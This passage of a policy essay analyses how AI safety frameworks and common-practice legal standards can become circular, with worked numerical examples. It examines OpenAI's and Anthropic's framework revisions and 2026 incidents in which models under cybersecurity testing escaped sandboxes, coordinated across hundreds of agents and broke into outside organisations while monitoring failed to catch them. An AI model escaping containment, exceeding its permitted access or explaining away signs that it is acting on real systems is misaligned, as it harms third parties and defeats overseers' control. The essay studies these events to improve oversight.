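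A company may weaken the wording of a commitment without weakening its conduct. Stelling and colleagues point out that it may have found the original commitment badly designed, or may have cut what it discloses while keeping the practice. Without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't tell which happened. An auditor should at least date every entry in a survey and check whether the company has since published a new version.

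The companies also take account of one another's practices. Anthropic's policy in force in 2025 said the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Where frameworks contain such clauses, the companies' judgements about what is adequate are not all independent, so agreement among twelve companies is weaker evidence than twelve independent judgements would be.

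### Promises and conduct

These surveys mainly cover documents, and a company may do less than it promises in its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them. A company may also do more than it writes down. Anthropic described open-ended testing for unknown risks in 2022, but the researchers gave no credit for it because it did not appear in the current framework and might have been a discontinued experiment.

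Their scores are also a poor measure of quality. A company can earn a good mark for defining capability thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five leaders. The researchers offer two possible explanations. Companies further from the frontier may find it easy to make ambitious promises because they do not expect to have to keep them soon, or the leaders may have something to learn.

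The choice of documents can change the ranking. In 2024, SaferAI assessed everything a company published. It later switched to frameworks alone because they are standing commitments, because large companies publish more than small ones, and because model cards vary in depth even within one company. On the new basis, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers model cards and safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Frameworks are the right evidence for a clause about what companies have promised, but a clause about what they do calls for the wider set of documents, and for inspection where the auditor can get it.

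An auditor can record one of three answers about each company's conduct: it carried out the measure for its latest model, it did not, or outsiders don't know. Suppose that of twelve developers, four demonstrably used a measure, two demonstrably did not, and six disclosed nothing. The true number is between four and ten. A majority is seven, so the auditor cannot say whether the measure is common without assuming what the six silent developers did. A regulator with the power to request records can reduce the number of unknowns. An auditor hired by one developer usually can't, because that developer's competitors have no duty to answer questions.

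### Using the Frontier Model Forum's reports as evidence

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include frontier developers, publishes technical reports on how they implement their frameworks. One report describes "emerging industry practices" for five kinds of safeguards: limiting what a model knows, training it to refuse harmful requests, detecting misuse, controlling access, and helping others build defences.

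An auditor who must interpret SB 53's phrase "industry-consensus best practices" has good reasons to consult such reports. Members know what they do in private, so their association can describe practices that no framework mentions. The statute lists consensus practices separately from national and international standards, which suggests that the legislature meant something less formal. Formal standards also change slowly, and ISO reviews its own every five years, according to Ziosi and colleagues. The Forum's report is also frank about weaknesses, acknowledging that a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's safety training and that the field lacks reliable methods for assessing how well such training works.

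The Frontier Model Forum's report does not establish a consensus. The Forum says that the practices it describes are primarily those of its members, that they include measures its members are still researching, and that other equally valid approaches exist. The report doesn't show how many members use each measure, so a reader can't distinguish a universal practice from one company's experiment. International standards, by contrast, require consensus and approval by a recognised body.

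If a regulator accepted the association's reports as the consensus, there would also be a conflict of interest, because the companies would be writing the test for their own legal duties. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Forum noted in another report that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage when its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. That may well be true, but companies under competitive pressure would be expected to say so.

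The weight a report deserves depends on who relies on it. A report is strong evidence against a member that claims a safeguard is unknown or impractical when the member's own association describes that safeguard as common. It gives much weaker support to a developer that argues it has done enough by doing what the report describes, because the Forum does not claim that these measures are sufficient for every model.

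### A worked count: outside testing before release

Suppose a clause requires "testing by outside evaluators before release, in line with industry practice". Neither large survey measures exactly that. Stelling and colleagues come closest, scoring frameworks on whether they provide for outsiders to replicate the company's evaluations. Anthropic scored 50%, OpenAI and Amazon 25%, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI 10%. The other five companies scored 0%.

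The level these scores set depends on the statistic used. A majority reading depends on whether more than half of the companies have the practice, so someone has to decide how much of a commitment counts as having it. A median reading uses the middle of the ranked scores, which for twelve companies is halfway between the sixth and seventh. A best-performer reading uses the top score. The table applies each reading to two invented developers. One has a framework that doesn't mention outside testing, which would score 0%. The other says in passing that it may invite outside evaluators where it sees fit, which would score about 10%.

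| Reading | Result among the twelve | Developer that says nothing | Developer that "may" invite evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, counting any score above 0% | 7 of 12, so some mention is common | Fails | Passes |
| Majority, counting scores of 50% or more | 1 of 12, so the practice is not common | Passes | Passes |
| Median | 10% | Fails | Passes |
| Best performer | 50% | Fails | Fails |

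The first two rows use the same scores and the same idea of a majority, but their results are opposite for the developer that says nothing. If a drafter writes "commonly used", whoever does the counting chooses which result applies.

The verdict also changes with the group of developers chosen. All five capability leaders scored above zero, so each mentions outside replication to some extent, although their median is still 10%. If the group is instead all twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments, and the eight without a published framework are given 0%, only seven mention the practice and the median falls to 0%. A developer that says nothing about outside replication then passes under both majority readings and under the median.

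How a practice is defined matters as much. The same survey has a separate criterion for involving external auditors, on which eleven of the twelve companies scored above zero. The median is again 10%, but the best performer is G42, with 90%, because it promises annual external audits of its compliance with its framework. G42 scored 0% on outside replication of evaluations, which its framework doesn't provide for. Someone who treated audits and tests as the same thing would therefore mistakenly take G42 as the model for outside testing.

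Even if the standard is read as what the best performer does, it demands fairly little. Stelling and colleagues note that outside involvement in evaluations remained discretionary at Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies they single out on this criterion. All twelve companies scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, so a clause that copied the best existing promise would not secure an independent report.

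How much the count matters depends on the law. Under SB 53, it mostly helps a reader judge whether a developer has described its industry accurately. The EU Code generally calls for independent external evaluation before release, regardless of what other companies do. METR's example framework illustrates a firm commitment. It gives outside evaluators access to the most capable versions of a model, including its reasoning traces and a version with minimal safeguards.

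The scores also don't show which developers use outside testers. The Frontier Model Forum lists external testers among the "possible approaches" to checking safeguards, alongside in-house teams and rewards for reporting flaws, but doesn't say how many developers use them. To find out, an auditor would have to check who tested each company's latest release, whether they finished before the release date, which version they could use, and whether the company could stop them from publishing.

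## Testing whether compliance is circular

Compliance is circular when a rule measures developers against conduct that those developers determine, as a group or individually. Under a standard based on common practice, a company complies if it matches what an auditor has found developers commonly do, but the companies under the rule may have set that level themselves.

### How the level moves when it follows practice

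Suppose five developers have safety levels of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, where a higher number means more protection, and their models are dangerous enough to require a 9. The law requires each developer to reach the group's average from the year before, which is 5. The developers at 5, 6 and 8 comply, although none of them reaches 9. The developers at 2 and 4 are in breach and have to respond.

If both rise to 5 while the two leaders stay at 6 and 8, the levels become 5, 5, 5, 6 and 8, and the next standard is 5.8. If everyone below 5.8 rises to it, the following standard is 6.28. From then on, only the best developer is above the standard, and the standard closes a fifth of its remaining distance to 8 each year. It approaches 8 but never reaches 9, because the rule gives nobody a reason to do more than the best developer already does.

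The leaders may instead treat the standard as permission to do less. If they relax to 5 while the other two rise to 5, all five developers will stay at 5 and comply indefinitely, even though 5 is four levels below what the risk calls for.

If the developers below the standard also respond slowly, the standard falls. Suppose the leaders relax to 5 and the others close only half of their gap each year. The levels become 3.5, 4.5, 5, 5 and 5, and the average drops to 4.6. The three developers at 5 can then relax again, so the next average is 4.48, and the standard eventually settles near 4.4. In the early years, a regulator would see its weakest companies improve steadily while the required level fell.

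The result also depends on whether the law uses the average or the median. With the median, the standard would stay at 5 in all three cases. The leaders wouldn't lower the median by relaxing to it, but they couldn't raise it either, however far ahead they were, because it changes only when the middle of the group does.

None of these calculations uses the 9 that the risk requires. If a new generation of models raised that number to 12, every standard would stay the same.

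### Upward drift in medicine

Practice-based standards can also become too demanding. The best-known account comes from medical malpractice law, which requires doctors to take reasonable care. Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, describes a feedback loop that starts when overcautious doctors do more than the law requires. Their extra caution becomes part of ordinary practice, which courts use to set the legal standard, so care that once exceeded the standard now only meets it. Doctors who want to avoid liability then have to do still more. Gibson considers the result wasteful because the law comes to require an unreasonable level of care.

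Gibson's general model requires that the law refer to real-world practice and that people depart from the practice the law expects of them. It doesn't require them to do more than the law expects. If they regularly do less and get away with it, the same loop can lower the standard.

In the medical version of the five-developer example, each developer aims for one level above the standard, to be safe, and nobody relaxes. The standard rises from 5 to 6.4, then to 7.52 and 8.52. In the fifth year it reaches 9.52, which is more than the risk warrants, and it continues to rise by one level a year.

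| How developers respond | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those below rise to the standard, leaders hold | 5 | 5.8 | 6.28 | Approaches 8 |
| Those below rise to the standard, leaders relax to it | 5 | 5 | 5 | Stays at 5 |
| Those below close half their gap, leaders relax to the standard | 5 | 4.6 | 4.48 | Settles near 4.4 |
| Everyone aims one level above the standard, leaders hold | 5 | 6.4 | 7.52 | Passes 9 in year 5 and keeps rising |

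AI developers have weaker reasons than doctors to be overcautious. A doctor who orders an unnecessary scan can usually pass the cost on to the patient or an insurer, and the scan gives some protection against a lawsuit. A developer that delays a release to run more tests bears much of the cost itself and may lose customers to a competitor. A standard based on common practice is therefore less likely to become stricter over time in AI for now, although large damages awards or heavy fines could change that. A drafter can't tell from the wording alone whether such a standard will become stricter or looser, because that depends on what caution costs and who pays for it.

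### When comparison with peers works

Regulating companies by comparing them with each other can, in theory, produce the right result. A local monopoly, such as a water company, has little reason to cut its costs if the regulator lets it charge customers for whatever it spends. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed basing the price each company receives on the costs of identical companies elsewhere. A company that cuts its costs below theirs keeps the difference as profit, and one that lets its costs rise above theirs loses money. Shleifer showed that each company then chooses the socially efficient amount of cost reduction. He noted that Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, was already paying hospitals in a similar way, by groups of related diagnoses.

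A safety standard set at average practice lacks most of the features that make the scheme work for water companies. A water company earns more for every pound it saves, but a developer that exceeds the average gets nothing from the rule. The water company also pays its own costs, so it shares its customers' interest in cutting them. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who have no dealings with the developer, so the developer has too little reason to find the right level of protection by itself.

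The companies also have to be comparable. Shleifer's scheme can adjust for differences between companies that the regulator can observe, such as their patients' diagnoses. Frontier developers differ in what their models can do, who uses them and how well the developers protect them, and outsiders can observe only some of these differences. A developer with a more dangerous model may need much more protection than average, but it can comply by matching competitors with less capable models.

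Drafters can fairly easily copy the scheme's practice of leaving a company's own figures out of its benchmark. In the example, each developer accounts for a fifth of the standard it has to meet. If the law compared each one with the average of the other four, the developer at 2 would have to reach 5.75 and could no longer lower its target by doing less. But the developer at 8 would have to reach only 4.25, so it could cut back even further and still comply.

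Leaving out a company's own figures doesn't help if all the companies move together. Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, point out that companies under such a scheme may have an incentive to collude, which undermines its efficiency. If every water company keeps its costs high, none of them looks inefficient and they can all charge more. In the AI example, the five developers could agree to drop to 3. They would be in breach for a year, while last year's average of 5 still applied, and from the second year all five would comply. The standard might fall in the same way without an agreement, if the leaders watch it and relax their own practices to match.

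Chong and Huet modelled two identical companies that repeatedly face the same choice, and found that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards the company that tells the truth. A safety regulator might similarly reward a developer that reports, with evidence, that the whole industry's safeguards are too weak. This is only an analogy, since the model concerns regulated monopolies, and frontier developers are neither identical nor limited to two.

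### A duty to follow one's own framework

A developer's compliance can be circular even without competitors. A law like California's holds a developer to a framework that it writes and may openly revise, so the developer can comply at level 5 this year and at level 3 the next.

A developer in this position usually controls the wording, decides whether a model has become dangerous enough to trigger a safeguard, and is the first to interpret any unclear passage.

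OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows that even a strict promise can be weak when the developer controls its wording. The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of dangerous capability. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI specifies these itself, so the halt ends when it has written something it considers sufficient. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and described stronger safeguards for its release. The safeguards may well be good, but the framework's text doesn't give outsiders a level to test them against.

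OpenAI had already announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of the company's main security document. OpenAI was revising its promises just as the most demanding ones began to apply. The timing isn't evidence of bad faith, because OpenAI had said in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

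Anthropic's record shows why a ban on revisions would be a poor solution. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished a round of evaluations three days late in 2024. The next version of its policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval led to rushed and therefore worse tests, though the change also looks like moving the deadline after missing it. The company had also promised to test with a sixfold safety margin between current models and a dangerous capability, then found that no existing technique could measure such a margin with confidence. A legal ban on revisions would have required it to keep a promise it could not meet. With the log, readers can at least see each change and judge the reason for it.

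A developer's decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold is harder to check. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its policy's threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required assessments that were more subjective than it would like, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risk rather than rely on those assessments alone. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that part of the case for changing the policy that month was the company's incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Declaring one crossed would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. A stricter promise can therefore make measurements less reliable when the company makes them itself.

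Companies can also choose which of their documents the law applies to. OpenAI now has two frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* designates itself as OpenAI's framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the other document, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes three tiers of dangerous cyber capability and promises "appropriate" mitigations to reduce the risk to acceptable levels, with OpenAI judging what is acceptable. The Preparedness Framework describes its High level for cybersecurity similarly but attaches specific safeguards to it. A regulator could argue that both documents bind the company, since OpenAI writes that together they describe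 its practices. If only the designated document counts, the company has fewer specific commitments that it could breach.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early allegation that a company had broken California's law depended on one row of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity. The group said this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning measures to prevent the model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

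OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. But it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it published with the model.

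Both readings have some support in the text. The column that lists safeguards for a High cyber model includes protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and doesn't mention autonomy, which favours The Midas Project. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the neighbouring column, which explains what could go wrong. The heading of the safeguards column calls them guidelines specific to each risk, so OpenAI can argue that a safeguard applies only where the risk it addresses is present. An independent reader had noticed the ambiguity long before the dispute. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch scorecard's blog, listed the misalignment safeguard as "probably" applying.

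The literal text favours the watchdog slightly, in my reading of neither party's interest but of the columns themselves.

The requirement has no condition attached, and a company that wanted one could have written it into the same column. The matter is also harder to settle from outside because large-scale internal deployment triggers the requirement, and only OpenAI knows how widely its staff were using the model.

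The question came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) noted that the models had reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to satisfy the autonomy condition that OpenAI had relied on in February. These were different models, so the incident doesn't settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards, but it makes it harder to treat the condition as unlikely to be met.

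The dispute was only about whether OpenAI had followed its framework. The Midas Project could allege a violation because the framework specified a safeguard and what would trigger it. If OpenAI added an autonomy condition to the safeguards column, future models without that ability would plainly comply, without anyone having to show that the weaker rule was adequate for the risk.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

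Some frameworks let a developer reduce its safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may do this if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. OpenAI must still keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support its claim that they are.

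This comparison is with the weakest relevant competitor, so it could be looser than a comparison with the average. In the five-developer example, the company at 8 could cite the company at 2 to justify dropping to 3. If all four of the better developers dropped to 3, the average would fall to 2.8, well below anything in the earlier scenarios.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk, the only one that refers to danger, should prevent some of this. But the company measures the increase in risk from a baseline that the competitor has already raised. Four developers could each conclude that their own relaxation adds little risk, even if the four together add a lot. In ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models.

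Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it reorganised its whole policy around the problem. Anthropic described the previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as amended that July, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

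An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
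- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two commitments don't require Anthropic to delay if the race is close and one competitor is careless, because Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor a field of careful competitors. Yet a delay might be most needed in that situation. The third commitment, by contrast, pulls Anthropic up towards better practice elsewhere, as the rising developers do in the first scenario.

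"Highly capable" refers to the policy's threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic has amended since February. In July it specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace of progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had found hard to define. The amendment also changed when two of the commitments about competitors apply.

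People disagree about how much the February revision changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had pushed for the revision, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. The author accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise was binding. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, a critic replied that the old text clearly presented itself as unconditional, so making the policy conditional was a massive change. The critic has the stronger case on the practical effect. Under the old policy, a competitor's weakness was a reason to seek an exception, while under the new one, Anthropic's strongest commitments don't begin until it has evidence about its competitors.

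OpenAI must confirm what a competitor has done before it may loosen its safeguards, so they stay in place when the evidence is poor. Anthropic's second commitment applies only if it has strong evidence about competitors, so without that evidence it is free to proceed. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. A drafter who allows any such clause should put the burden of proof on the company that wants to do less, as OpenAI's does.

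Anthropic's policy has protections that a simple comparison with competitors lacks. The company must report the absolute level of risk from its models, even when it thinks they add little to the danger from everyone else's. Readers can therefore learn that the risk is high, although the policy may still permit the company to continue. If an argument about competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body, must approve the risk report.

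### Whether one developer's restraint makes a difference

Defenders of these clauses argue that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the others proceed, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would lose its place at the frontier, and with it the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. On this view, an unconditional promise may greatly reduce a company's influence while adding very little safety.

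The argument is most convincing when a criminal can choose between models. Suppose two models can help with a biological weapon, but only one refuses reliably. The criminal will use the other one, so strengthening the first model's refusals further achieves little. This holds only if the model with weaker refusals is as capable and as easy to obtain. But a company at the frontier often has the most capable model, and then its own safeguards determine whether anyone can misuse that capability.

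This argument is much less convincing when the danger comes from the developer's own operations. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 2% chance per year of letting a model escape its test environment and cause serious damage. The chance of at least one escape is about 9.6%. If one developer halves its own risk, the total falls to about 8.7%, even if the other four change nothing. If it doubles its risk because a competitor is careless, the total rises to about 11.5%. The Hugging Face break-in was this kind of event, and laxer testing at another company would not have made it less harmful.

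OpenAI's response to the break-in is some evidence that a leading developer can slow down by itself. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Its announcement didn't make any of this conditional on competitors. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was also holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met the company's safety standards. These steps followed a public failure, when restraint also protected OpenAI's reputation, so they don't show that a developer would accept a long pause in calmer times. Anthropic is worried about a longer and more costly pause, and it acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

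The defence also leaves out that when the law refers to common practice, one developer's conduct helps to set every other developer's duty. In the first scenario, the standard approaches 8 because one company stays at 8. If that company relaxed to the standard every year and the others behaved as before, the standard would approach only 6, and every developer would eventually have two fewer levels of protection.

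Practices also spread between developers when no law requires it. OpenAI acknowledges in the Preparedness Framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

Where the defence holds, it supports a rule that binds all developers better than it supports an exception for a single developer. Anthropic draws much the same conclusion, and recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate. OpenAI argued in August 2026 that California's law should go further, although it had lobbied against the law the year before, according to Fortune (2026). An expert cited in the article warned that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's head start by hindering competitors. That risk is a reason to examine who writes the common rule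 and what it costs smaller companies to comply.

### A short test for drafters

A drafter can check a clause with one question: if every developer halved its effort tomorrow, would anyone be in breach?

Counting only developers that comply today helps, because an average nearly always leaves somebody below it. The drafter should also ask the question twice, once for the day after the change and once for after the next industry survey or the next revision of the developers' frameworks. In the example, halving the levels gives 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. All five developers are then in breach of last year's average of 5. A year later the standard is 2.5, and the three that complied at the start comply again.

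| What the clause requires | The day after | After the next survey or revision |
|---|---|---|
| Current average practice | No new breaches | No new breaches |
| Last year's average practice | All in breach | The original three comply again |
| The developer's own framework | Breach of any specific promise | No breach, if the developer has published a weaker version |
| Best practice as defined in the EU Code | Breach is possible, if providers still accept the stronger methods as best | No breach, if their view of what is best has fallen too |
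| Security against the attackers specified in the EU Code | Breach, if the defences no longer withstand them | The same |

If the last column shows no breach, the developers control the required level. Even if it shows one, that level may be too low. Under a law that fixed the minimum at 3, for example, the developers that fell to 2 and 2.5 would be in breach, but a company could comply by providing only a third of the protection the risk requires.

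## Comparing common practice with the risk

In the five-developer example, the risk required a safety level of 9, so an average of 5 was clearly too low. Real models have no such number, but an auditor can still judge whether common practice is too weak for the risk by working out what would control a particular harm and checking whether the usual measures do that.

### A method for judging lag

The auditor has to begin with a harm specific enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. For example, instead of the vague "unsafe testing", the auditor could use "a model under test gains unauthorised access to the computers of an organisation that never agreed to take part", which happened several times in 2026.

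The auditor then states what it would take to keep that harm under control, before looking at what any company does. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the same order in established risk management, where an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk first and compares its findings with them later. One of the paper's examples of a safety goal is that no single failure may cause a death. A similar goal for model testing would be that no single failure lets a model break into an outside system. To meet it, a developer would have to isolate the test environment from the internet, confirm the isolation before each run, and have a monitor that can stop the run if the isolation fails.

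The criterion also needs to include an incident rate, because developers run so many of these tests. Irregular, a company that tests models for several leading developers, reports in its statement *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer that ran 100,000 such tests a year would have ten incidents a year. To expect only one in a decade, it would need a rate of one in a million. If isolation alone fails once in 10,000 runs, the monitor has to stop 99 of every 100 runs that get past isolation to reach that rate.

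The last step is to check whether the common measure controls the risk from current models. Scores for written frameworks don't show this, since a company may promise a measure that doesn't work. If the measure fails, the auditor also has to determine whether the company applied it properly. If the measure fails even when applied properly, common practice is inadequate for the risk. But if it would have worked and the company applied it carelessly, the company fell short of common practice, and the standard itself may be adequate.

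### What went wrong in the 2026 tests

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it a simulated target and telling it to break in. They usually switch off the safeguards included in customers' versions, because they learn little about what a model can do if it refuses the task. Safety then depends mostly on the sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which the model works.

OpenAI's sandbox failed in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models under test got around the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the models exploited previously unknown flaws. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, found that roughly 1,200 agents (separately running copies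 of a model) had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

OpenAI had stronger safeguards than the ones it used in these tests. It already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant those findings were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such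 warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The alert that exposed the activity came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began.

The estimate about monitoring is OpenAI's own. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the outside investigation, explains that its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. The investigators spent six days at the company, which chose the dates they could examine. They stand by their findings but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting decisions. Their report is good evidence of the scale of the attack but leaves open whether the safeguards were adequate.

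The incidents at Irregular had a simpler cause. The tests should have been offline, but a misconfiguration had left Irregular's environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed, so the problem had existed for about six months before anyone reported it.

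In August, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Irregular was also involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI's incident involving Irregular was separate from the Hugging Face break-in, which happened in OpenAI's own test environment.

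Because all four companies used the same partner, their practices were not independent. An auditor who compared their arrangements might have taken the similarity as a sign that the arrangement was sound. Irregular says a single test scenario affected several of its customers.

Two experts quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) disagree about what the incidents mean for the industry's standards. One considers keeping models off the internet during tests a matter of "basic control measures", which suggests that existing practice was adequate and somebody failed to follow it. The other, who runs a rival testing company, suspects that the field needs new best practices. Irregular's open connection fits the first explanation, since ordinary isolation would have prevented those incidents. But nobody caught the connection for months, which suggests that the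 usual checks were too weak and so supports the second. The Hugging Face break-in also fits the second explanation better, because OpenAI had isolated and checked its sandbox and the models still got out.

### Whether the companies would have complied

If a clause had required "the measures that frontier developers commonly use to contain models under test", switching off the safeguards would not have breached it, since Anthropic describes this as standard for cybersecurity tests.

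Whether developers meet the isolation clause depends on how an auditor reads it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would probably all pass if the clause only requires a test environment that is supposed to be isolated, but they fail if it requires the isolation to work. The second reading makes the clause a performance-based standard, which states the result and leaves the means to the developer, so what other companies commonly do no longer matters.

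Continuous live monitoring wasn't common practice. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the Hugging Face tests. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Even if Meta and Google had monitored every test live, only two of the four companies would have done so, which is not a majority. A developer without full live monitoring would therefore have met a standard based on common practice, although the criterion above requires such monitoring.

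The result might differ under the EU Code's definition of best practice, which depends on what providers accept as best. OpenAI monitored models' reasoning elsewhere, so it presumably thought the method useful. Nobody seems to have asked the other providers whether they considered this monitoring the best way to supervise tests.

There is little public evidence about Meta. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) describes the company's statement as "very brief and vague". In a letter to Meta, Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, criticised "the industry's testing norms" and asked which internal standards governed the isolation of test environments and whether Meta had followed them. For Anthropic, the main gap in the evidence concerns the period before its review began. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained that the company had not said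 whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, or who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

| Company | What failed | Result under a clause about common measures | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A sandbox it had tested; monitoring that did not cover the tests | Probably compliant | Whether competitors would have acted on similar warnings |
| Anthropic | A partner's configuration; review of transcripts was only partial | Probably compliant, unless isolation has to work | Whether anyone checked the network logs before July |
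| Meta | A partner's configuration | Probably compliant on isolation, unless it has to work; otherwise unclear | Its internal standards, and whether it followed them |
| Google | A test run by the same partner | Unclear | What isolation and monitoring it required |

Further investigation could fill some of these gaps. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active during an incident and whether the planned fixes address its causes. METR has since agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four Claude incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident period.

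What the criterion has to include depends on what caused the incidents. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had also tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been too willing to cause harm in pursuit of a task. Anthropic still believes that working isolation would have prevented the incidents. But if models behave this way, a developer that relies only on isolation has no other safeguard when the isolation fails.

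### How quickly practice changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It had new rules by 31 August, less than six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. When a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly has internet access, new software now blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

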